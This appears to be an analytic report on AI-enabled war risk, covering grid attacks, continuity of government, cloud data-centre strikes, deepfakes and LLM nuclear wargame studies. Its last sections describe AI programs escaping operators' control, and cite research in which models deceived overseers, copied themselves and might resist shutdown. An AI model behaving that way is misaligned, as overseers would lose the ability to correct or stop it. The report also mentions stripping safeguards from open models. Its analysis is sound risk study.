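Manual operation, a much older defence, ended the 2015 blackout. It requires enough trained staff, switches that still work by hand, and passable roads. A utility that has replaced most of its field crews with remote control would take longer to recover. Recovery would be harder still if crews had to reach dozens of wind farms in a snowstorm, or a substation under drone attack.

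AI companies also limit who can use their strongest models for hacking. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions only to approved security specialists. It reports that the version available to everyone else refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice and block the account.

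These limits don't stop a government that has its own models, and they become less useful as other developers catch up. The NCSC cites an AISI estimate that open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, are usually four to six months behind the best models. Astra was released in mid-November, so open models could match it between March and May 2027. The delay gives defenders some time, but it is shorter than the year between two maintenance shutdowns.

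### Does attack or defence gain more?

AI will probably help attackers more than defenders over the next year or two, especially against old industrial equipment. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attackers can tolerate an AI agent's failed attempts, but a grid operator has to check an agent's changes to network settings before they go live, since a mistake could cause a blackout.

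In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. So far, AI has mostly let more people attack more organisations through flaws that those organisations could have fixed. That is bad for hospitals and small water companies, but it doesn't show that AI can black out a country. The agency expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

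Over five or ten years, defenders could gain the advantage. They can inspect their own code and designs, which attackers often can't see, and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 serious flaws. If AI helps its developers fix 50 a month while new code adds 20, they will clear the backlog in just under three years. But if AI-written code adds 60 a month, the backlog will grow by 10 a month.

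Even then, only utilities that install the new software would benefit. Published patches can also help attackers, because they reveal the flaw in every system that hasn't been updated. A country that updates its office computers within hours but leaves its substations without updates for 20 years could become easier to black out, even as most of its computers become safer.

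## How can a state keep working when its leaders, records and data centres are attacked?

A state can keep working after such attacks if the law names a successor, officials can still reach one another, and copies of its records survive somewhere else. Planners call these arrangements continuity of government. Iran chose a new supreme leader eight days after an Israeli air strike killed his predecessor. Ukraine got its property and birth registers running again within weeks of a cyberattack in December 2024.

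Many things have to work for a state to pay a pension. A minister or a lawful deputy must authorise the spending, and the ministry must be able to contact its regional offices and a bank. A register must list who is entitled to how much, and the bank's computers must move the money. If the local pension office has moved, the pensioner must also believe the message giving the new address.

An attacker with AI can target every step. Software can help track the minister, hackers can disrupt the phones or delete the register, a drone can hit the bank's data centre, and a cloned voice can send the pensioner to the wrong town. But most of these attacks are also possible without AI.

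### The killing of Ali Khamenei

Israeli jets bombed the Tehran compound of Ali Khamenei, Iran's leader since 1989, on the morning of 28 February 2026, at the start of the war. The bombing killed him, the defence minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Israel's military says it killed more than 250 other senior officials over the next month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026).

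Under Iran's constitution, when the leader dies, a council of the president, the chief justice and a senior cleric takes over until the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 elected clerics, chooses a successor. The council formed the next day. The assembly could not meet safely, so it voted online on 3 March. Israel bombed the assembly's building in Qom, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that no members were there.

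Some officials reportedly objected to the online vote, arguing that the constitution required assembly members to vote in person, and this delayed the announcement. The assembly named Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March. The Revolutionary Guards had reportedly pressured members to choose him. The procedure filled the post quickly but gave opponents reasons to question the result.

Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was badly injured in the strike that killed his father, Ali Khamenei. By early June he had issued about a dozen written messages but had not appeared in public, according to an AFP report in Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he missed his father's main funeral ceremonies in July and sent no written message. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei*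 (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions.

Banks and government offices stayed open at reduced capacity during the bombing, and the armed forces kept fighting. By December, Mojtaba Khamenei was consolidating his power and promoting hardliners close to him, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026).

### Would Israel have found him without AI?

Khamenei was probably easier to target because he was above ground at a known address. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, says nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been hacked and Israel had watched through them for years. Algorithms used the images and other data to work out bodyguards' addresses, working hours and routes, and whom they usually protected. Israel also used software to map who dealt with whom and to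 find new people to watch.

But the United States also had a human source who could confirm the meeting that morning, and Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm a target's location independently. Khamenei was in neither of his two bunkers, which Israel's bombs could not have reached. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they had monitored his inner circle's almost weekly meetings for much of the past year.

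AI may have mattered more for the later killings, when the surviving officials were trying to hide. Israeli officials credit a classified AI platform that searches intercepted data for clues to leaders' movements. They have an interest in making it sound powerful, and outsiders can't check how many of the 250 it helped to find. American forces also used Claude in the campaign, but The Soufan Center (2026) notes that the details are not public. No public evidence connects Claude to Khamenei's death.

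The surveillance creates a dilemma for any government under attack, because its officials can be found if they use phones but have trouble governing without them. Iran restricted its guards' phones in 2025, but an Israeli official said the guards checked them when their shifts ended. Iran had also routed the country's communications through central hubs so that it could cut off the public's internet. A former Western intelligence official said hackers inside those hubs could read the messages of the leaders' staff and relatives.

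Preparations for an emergency can also help the attacker. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Israeli hackers went after databases listing the places where Iran's leaders would retreat in a crisis. If a state keeps such a list on a network, an enemy may be able to steal it and use it to choose targets.

### Do states collapse when their leaders are killed?

*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) studied 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. The people around a dictator generally have a lot to lose, so they have a reason to agree on a successor.

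Assassins may strike when a regime is already weak. To separate the effect of the killing from that of the weakness, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful attempts on national leaders since 1875 with failed ones. Whether a bullet hits or narrowly misses is largely luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one. In democracies, successful attempts made no clear difference to institutions.

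This is evidence that individual leaders matter, but a state can change its political system without collapsing. Most of the assassins acted alone or in small groups, whereas a foreign air force that kills a leader while bombing his country may make people rally behind the surviving leaders or become too afraid to protest.

Research on armed groups is more divided. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, examined 207 groups and found that those that lost a leader were more likely to end. The effect was largest in a group's first year, had halved by the time a group was ten years old, and may have disappeared after about twenty years. Jordan (2009), in *When Heads Roll*, found that killing or capturing leaders often did not work and could help large, old or religious groups survive.

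On both accounts, an old organisation with established rules is hard to destroy by killing its leaders. The Lebanese group Hezbollah was about 40 years old when Israel killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024, and it named a successor a month later. The Islamic Republic is 47 years old and has a constitution, courts and a large army.

A state that survives attacks on its leaders may still become harder to deal with. Israeli officials acknowledge that more militant subordinates have often replaced the Iranians Israel killed. On 17 March, Israel killed Ali Larijani, the head of Iran's national security council, who had reportedly backed more moderate candidates for supreme leader. Killing leaders who could agree to a ceasefire and make others obey it can prolong the damage to the rest of the country.

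### Why did losing two sites defeat the cloud's backups?

Many governments and banks now store their data in the cloud, renting space on computers owned by companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Tom's Hardware article *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

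AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and cooling. The Emirates region has three. According to Fortune (2026), they lie within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone. According to the company's updates, collected in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), the service worked normally after the first zone lost power. When the second zone failed, customers had trouble saving and retrieving data.

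A single zone cannot replace three, partly because it lacks the capacity. If each zone normally runs at 60% of its capacity, two can do the work of all three by running at 90%, but one would have to run at 180%. The surviving zone's data may also be out of date. Many databases keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only when at least two copies record it, so operators cannot tell from one surviving copy alone whether it includes the latest change.

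The design works well against accidents. If each of the three zones has a 1% chance per year of a disabling fire or flood, and these accidents are independent, two or more zones will fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. But an attacker can send drones at all three. If each attack has a 60% chance of success, the chance of losing at least two zones is 65%.

The large banks Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruptions, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan and the taxi and food delivery app Careem. Several of the apps were working again within days. The news site EnterpriseAM came back online by moving to another AWS region and restoring missing data from its own computers.

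The physical damage lasted much longer. *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted at the end of April. That month Bahrain lost a second zone, which took its whole region offline. In September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

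*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that many government agencies, banks and health services must by law keep their data inside the country. Some may therefore have had to wait because they could not legally restore it abroad. The paper names no agency that lost records this way, and neither government has published a list, so the damage to state records is unknown.

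Most states lack a detailed picture of which essential services depend on which data centres, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. A government could learn only after an attack on a data centre that its tax office and emergency payments system both relied on it.

There is no public evidence that AI guided the drones, but it may have helped make the data centres a target, because armed forces run AI on commercial clouds. RUSI says AWS hosts Maven, for example. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to reveal how such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. But Iran probably didn't know whether these sites did any military work, and their status as lawful targets is disputed. Iran might have attacked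 them anyway, to hurt American companies and the Gulf economies.

### The attack on Ukraine's registers

On 19 December 2024, hackers disabled state registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, which record births, marriages, companies and property. Ukraine blamed Russia. Many people could not sell their homes because notaries had no way to check ownership. Registry offices went back to recording births and deaths on paper.

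A pro-Russian group said it had deleted the data and the backups. The ministry restored the registers in stages over about a month, so at least one usable copy must have survived. No public evidence shows that the hackers used AI, but AI is getting better at breaking into office networks, which could make similar attacks cheaper.

A continuously updated copy protects data against a missile strike, but if a hacker deletes records, the deletions may be copied too. A state therefore needs some offline copies, which are always slightly out of date. If a register changes 10,000 times a day and officials make an offline copy once a week, an attack can destroy up to 70,000 changes. Re-entering them from paper at five minutes each would take 100 clerks a little over seven working days. Without paper records, many of the changes would be permanently lost.

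Altered records could be worse than deleted ones. An intruder who changed the listed owners of a few thousand houses might go unnoticed for months, while every new backup preserved the false entries. Estonia guards against this by storing digital fingerprints of records, which are short codes calculated from the records' contents. Even a small change to a record produces a different code, so officials can detect the change, but they still need an old copy to recover the original entry.

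### Keeping copies abroad

Estonia keeps copies of its most important databases at a data centre in Luxembourg that it calls a data embassy. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the site without Estonia's permission, as with an ordinary embassy. The copies include records of land ownership, pensions and identity documents, and the text of the laws. If an invader occupied the whole country, an exiled government could still show who owned which house.

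Ukraine had to move its data quickly. Its law required many state bodies to keep their data in the country until parliament relaxed the rule a week before Russia invaded in February 2022. According to Microsoft, an early Russian missile attack targeted a government data centre. Amazon sent in suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland and said that Ukraine had moved more than 10 petabytes of data to Amazon's cloud within months. Sending that much data over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 93 days. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its main systems abroad in less than 45 days.

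Foreign copies have limits:

- **Access.** A ministry in Kyiv can't use a server in Frankfurt if its own internet connection or electricity fails. It needs satellite links and generators as well.
- **Dependence.** The host country or the company could withdraw its help. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it had been providing.
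- **Safety.** A copy in a neighbouring country may be within range of the same missiles, and hackers can reach one anywhere.

The Gulf's data-residency rules help protect data from foreign courts and spies, which may gain access to it if it is held abroad. Encryption reduces this risk if the state keeps the keys. But the state then also has to keep copies of the keys safe, since losing the keys would be as bad as losing the data.

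### Cash, paper and delegated authority

Wages and pensions depend on banks, which are attractive targets. In June 2025, a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data belonging to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank that serves the armed forces. Customers reported that they couldn't use their accounts. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a few years ago Israel had stopped members of Iran's Basij militia from withdrawing money at cash machines.

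People can pay in cash when networks are down, but only until their cash runs out. The Dutch central bank advises households to keep €70 per adult and €30 per child, enough for about three days. A couple with two children would therefore keep €200, but they would need €5,600 to get through an outage as long as the 84-day average in Puerto Rico. Few families keep that much at home. The state would have to bring in more cash by road and hand it out to people in queues, which are dangerous in a war. In September 2025, a Russian bomb killed at least 24 people in the Ukrainian village of Yarova as residents were collecting their pensions.

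To hand out cash fairly, officials need a list of who is owed what. A printed list of pensioners, updated every three months, would not show who had recently died or fled, but it would let a post office pay most people roughly the right amount. An occupying army could also use the list to find former soldiers or officials.

A state can keep making decisions during an attack if it has delegated authority in advance. A law can let a regional governor spend emergency money, or a deputy minister sign contracts, once they have lost contact with the capital for a set time. They then don't have to reveal their location by calling for permission. The law should also specify when these powers lapse, or two people may both claim them once contact returns. Iran's experience suggests that states should also decide beforehand whether a parliament or assembly may vote online.

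Delegating military decisions is riskier. Local commanders who can fire without new orders can keep fighting if their superiors are killed, but they may also keep firing after their superiors agree to stop. RUSI leaves open whether Iran's remaining leaders or a junior commander decided to attack the data centres.

### How much harm do forged messages do?

Forged messages from leaders have so far had little visible effect on wars. On 16 March 2022, hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The forgery was crude, the government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect one, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real video. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake. In June 2023, hacked Russian stations broadcast a fake speech in which Vladimir Putin declared martial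 law in border regions. The Kremlin denied that the speech was real, and there was no known mass reaction.

These cases don't show that a better forgery would fail. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2021) describes an experiment in which nearly half of participants believed a fake video of a politician in a scandal. About as many believed the same story when it was presented as text or audio, which suggests that video added little. Forgeries have improved a great deal since then, but people have also had more practice at doubting them.

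*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 1,200 tweets about deepfakes in the Ukraine war and found many people dismissing real videos as fake. People could also dismiss a real evacuation order from their government. The problem is especially awkward for Iran, because written statements from a leader whom nobody has seen are easy to forge and hard for the public to check.

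Whether people believe a false warning may depend more on the channel it comes through than on the quality of the forgery. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile warning to phones across the state. It was a plain text message, but many people ran for shelter because it came through the official alert system. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones. Hackers who got into such a system during a bombardment could send people onto the roads or keep them in a building that was about to be hit.

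Forgeries aimed at a few officials may also be more dangerous than those aimed at a whole country, since fewer people have a chance to spot them. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. In 2025, someone imitated the voice of the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers and other officials. American officials said the attempt failed.

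A treasury clerk who gets an unusual order can detect most forgeries by calling the supposed sender back on a known number, but in a war the call may not go through. The Irish Times reported that before the strike on Khamenei, Israel interfered with about a dozen phone masts so that anyone calling to warn his guards would find the line busy. Officials who have agreed on codewords beforehand can still check an order that arrives by radio or courier.

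## What would a catastrophic AI-enabled war look like, and how likely is it?

The most likely catastrophic AI-enabled war is a longer or more one-sided version of the war in Ukraine, in which strikes damage power and water systems faster than they can be repaired, for years. Three others are less likely but could be much worse: a war between great powers (states such as the United States, China and Russia) that leaves whole countries without electricity for weeks, a war that turns nuclear, and a war in which AI systems act outside their operators' control. Nobody has a reliable probability for any of these. For a power outage of more than a month during a great-power war, estimates of the annual probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200, depending on which reasonable-looking assumptions are used.

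### What can scenarios and wargames show?

Scenario analysis means working through a possible future to find out what could happen and what preparation would help. Planners might start with a blockade that stops a country's gas imports in January, then ask which power stations would close and who would lose heating first. A participating hospital may discover that its fuel supplier uses the blocked port, and it can fix that weakness without knowing how likely a blockade is.

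The exercise gives no probability, and a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If a scenario requires five events, each with an even chance once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance.

In a wargame, people make decisions in a scenario while an opponent or an umpire responds. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, explain that the players' reasons can be as valuable as their moves, which is why organisers question the players afterwards. Nuclear planners depend on such games because no two states have fought a nuclear war. In 1983 an American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

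A single wargame can reveal a danger that planners had missed, but it can't show how often that danger would arise. If three of ten runs of a game end in nuclear war, the true rate for that game could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More runs would narrow that range, but they would still describe only the game and its players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) point out that games encourage players to act, while real leaders often prefer to wait.

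### A long regional campaign

In this scenario, neither side can win the war quickly, so one spends years attacking the other's power and water systems to wear it down. AI helps the attacker notice that a substation is working again, find the crew repairing the next one, and guide drones through jamming. The country under attack loses a third or more of its electricity in the coldest or hottest months, and water and heating fail along with it.

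Early signs of catastrophe would include second strikes on newly repaired equipment, attacks on repair crews, and a shrinking stock of spare transformers. Some of these signs have already appeared in Ukraine, though in most cases AI's role is unproven. A much smaller campaign could be catastrophic for a country without Ukraine's repair crews and foreign help.

### A great-power war with weeks of national outages

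A great-power war could start if American ships tried to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, or if Russia and NATO clashed. AI would help each side choose targets, coordinate drones and break into many networks at once. AI's most dangerous effect would be to make many power stations and substations fail within a few days of each other, before utilities could share crews and spare parts.

Tens of millions of people could lose power, running water and card payments for several weeks. Areas that lost large transformers could wait a year or more for replacements. A year-long, nationwide outage could plausibly kill millions. Warning signs might include intruders in many utilities at once, governments telling their citizens to leave the region, and shipping insurers withdrawing cover.

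Three things make such a war less likely than it sounds. Most of the weapons that could hit Taiwan's grid from the Chinese coast can't reach the American mainland. Attacking a nuclear power's home territory also risks nuclear retaliation. Russia has fired tens of thousands of drones and missiles at Ukraine without keeping the whole country dark for a month, but Taiwan, unlike Ukraine, couldn't import electricity from its neighbours.

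### Could a smaller war set it off?

Most research on AI and war concerns great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that this neglects civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. It argues that these wars could lead to catastrophe if great powers are drawn in, terrorists learn new methods from them, or armies are pushed into using AI that they can't control. There were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

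To estimate the danger of smaller wars drawing in great powers, they multiply four quantities: the number of smaller wars, the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the share of those that escalate to a direct clash each year, and the share of clashes that leaders fail to calm. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 60 wars, great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, 2% of those escalate to a direct clash each year, and leaders fail to calm 10% of the clashes. The result is 0.012 great-power wars a year, or about one every 83 years.

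If AI leaves leaders less time to think, and they calm only 80% of the clashes instead of 90%, the failures double and so does the risk, to one war every 42 years. When crisis management usually works, a small decline in its success rate can matter more than a large rise in the number of wars.

This argument has some historical support. The Korean War began in June 1950 between two small states, and within five months American and Chinese troops were fighting each other. Kempkey and colleagues say that no conflict escalated to great-power war during the Cold War, which is correct only if China was not yet a great power. They attribute the absence of escalation to direct communication, having hours to decide, and loose ties between patrons and the forces they backed, and they expect AI to weaken these safeguards. So far, however, great powers have supported opposite sides in Ukraine for years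 without fighting each other directly.

The evidence on terrorism is weaker. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, which shows that methods of warfare can spread quickly. But Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that this spread has so far involved human skill rather than knowledge of AI.

They set out to test whether the catastrophic risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power wars. Their evidence can't settle that, because they don't estimate the risk from great-power war, and they judge only whether AI raises a risk, not by how much. The evidence does support their more modest conclusion that researchers shouldn't assume the gap is large.

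### Would states bomb each other's AI data centres?

Some strategists expect AI itself to become a reason for attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state comes close to building an AI that would let it dominate its rivals, it should expect them to sabotage the project. Rivals could start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper argues that this threat could keep the peace, because a state that expected to lose its data centres would have less reason to race ahead.

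A nuclear power might plausibly prefer to act first if it expected a rival's technical breakthrough to leave it unable to respond to an attack. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, worry about the United States being left in that position, but in November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

An attacker would need to know when to strike an AI developer's data centre. Satellites can show how big the data centre is and how much electricity it receives, but not how close its software is to a breakthrough. The strike might also achieve little if the developer had copies of the software and spare computers elsewhere.

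States have faced a similar choice before. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in 1963–64, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither country attacked. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Between nuclear powers, secret sabotage therefore seems more likely than bombing. Sabotage is also dangerous, because a state that expects it may blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Once a war has started, data centres that serve the enemy's armed forces are obvious targets, as Iran's attacks in the Gulf showed. Such strikes are more likely to happen during a great-power war than to start one.

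### How could an AI-enabled war turn nuclear?

A state that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's advance. A state might also use one because it wrongly thinks a nuclear attack has begun. This could happen if an enemy, trying to stop its army from detecting forces, destroys radars or satellites that also warn of nuclear attack. AI could add to the danger by finding these targets faster than planners can check what else the targets are used for, by making leaders feel they must decide at once, or by giving leaders bad advice.

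The bomb dropped on Hiroshima, small by today's standards, killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. A full nuclear exchange between great powers could kill many millions and destroy the governments and aid networks that would normally help survivors. The damage would last for years, even if the explosions ended within hours. Signs of danger would include warheads leaving storage, bombers moving to scattered airfields, warning satellites failing, and unanswered calls on the emergency lines between capitals.

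Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise doesn't cover the advice leaders receive before they decide. Researchers have studied what that advice might be like by having language models play the leaders.

### What did the early simulations find?

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. In each run, copies of one language model played eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers gave each action an escalation score, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. They tested five models in three situations, running each model ten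 times in each situation.

All five models escalated at the start, and none clearly moved towards peace over the two weeks. In the scenario that began without an attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks accounted for up to 0.2% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, and about 7% of those taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

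These models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that a 2025 study of 12 newer ones found similar results.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that instructions can greatly reduce how much a model escalates. They repeated part of the experiment with a small model that had little safety training. When they told it to think about ways to calm the situation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and its few nuclear attacks stopped. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. A test of one model is too little evidence for that conclusion, and even the calmer versions escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

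### Payne's nuclear crises

The simulations that drew the most attention in 2026 were far more violent. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

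At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and always lost. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also involved different crises, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, testing only without deadlines could have made the model look much safer than it was.

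The rules also pushed the games towards war. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Another rule simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Accidents never made a move milder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, points out that this rule produced two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

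The 95% figure is for whole games, and the rate for single decisions was much lower. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose a tactical nuclear strike on military targets, or anything worse, in at most 11% of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. Long crises are therefore a concern even when advice is usually cautious, because a fairly rare choice becomes almost certain over enough decisions.

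### Newer tests give a calmer picture

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of a game. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, varied the country and the wording, and repeated every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose a nuclear attack most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model.

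A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the instructions were in Japanese instead of English, with nothing else changed. An official who asks once, in one language, could therefore mistake a chance result for advice the model gives consistently.

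League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the players had no assigned goal, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The test doesn't prove that the goal explains the difference between this study and Payne's, because it had only a few runs and its players could invent their own moves, which Payne's players could not.

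If it does, the finding is only partly reassuring, because a headquarters at war would almost certainly give its software a goal, and "win" is an obvious one. Elbaum and Panter's result suggests that the goal should also include what the user wants to avoid.

### Are models playing leaders any guide to leaders?

Panda and Reddie object that wargames played by language models provide evidence about how the models behave, not about how people would. They think models escalate partly because much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and little of it explains how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, so those doubts are missing from the text that models learn from.

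Payne's games can't show that a president would fire in the same situation, and he had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* describes a study that did, comparing language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

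*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, three of them about international tensions. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. All the models chose harsher actions in the second round, yet they mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. A leader who judged the advice by its tone could miss how aggressive it was.

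Payne replies that AI doesn't need launch authority to have influence. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but models already advise the people who plan strategy. League and Dawson add that teams of people and AI may make future decisions, so researchers need to study both.

Military training is another, less obvious route to such a war. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) examined whether AI could play a realistic enemy in a NATO exercise about an Arctic crisis. Officers who train against software that escalates too readily may come to expect the same from the real enemy.

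The harm from bad AI advice depends on whether people follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports experiments in which people at the US Military Academy were less likely than the general public to trust AI too much. This is encouraging, but experiments lack the pressure of war. The study also describes a risk that official procedures could require soldiers to trust a system more than it deserves. None of this research measures how much AI advice would change the chance of nuclear war.

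### A war in which AI acts outside its operators' control

Loss of control could begin with an ordinary wartime decision, such as releasing an AI program into enemy networks to spread and disable whatever it finds. The program might enter systems its operators never meant to attack, or continue after a ceasefire. Autonomous drones could also keep attacking after losing contact with their operators. In a more extreme case, an AI system would pursue its own aims and resist attempts to shut it down.

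Software used in war has spread beyond its intended limits before. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread around the world, halted the shipping company Maersk's computers, and caused damage that the American government estimated at about $10 billion. NotPetya didn't use modern AI and couldn't change its methods. A program that could write new attacks as defenders blocked the old ones might cause outages in many countries outside the war.

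If an AI attack program stopped following orders, the incident might last hours if its operators could still switch it off, or months if it kept copying itself to new machines. Early signs would be attacks on targets that no side had a reason to hit, activity that continued after an order to stop, and operators who couldn't say how many copies were running.

Generous and colleagues argue that an AI system outside human control could threaten a country as seriously as an enemy state. They cite research in which models deceived their overseers and showed some ability to copy themselves. Defence planners assume a human opponent with something to lose, and threats might not deter such a system. But the research findings came mostly from laboratories, and the system would also need computers, electricity and ways to survive attempts to remove it.

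Kempkey and colleagues think war makes this more likely, because armies in a hurry skip safety checks and states short of staff give software more authority. They call it the most speculative part of their argument. Armed forces also have a strong reason to avoid weapons whose behavior they can't predict.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) usefully calls for separate evidence for each step in such scenarios: a harmful failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure to recover. NotPetya is evidence that wartime software can spread too far, but not that people would be unable to stop or repair the damage, since Maersk rebuilt its network within about two weeks. Several of the steps needed for a permanent global collapse have no evidence from any real event.

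### Could AI steady a crisis instead?

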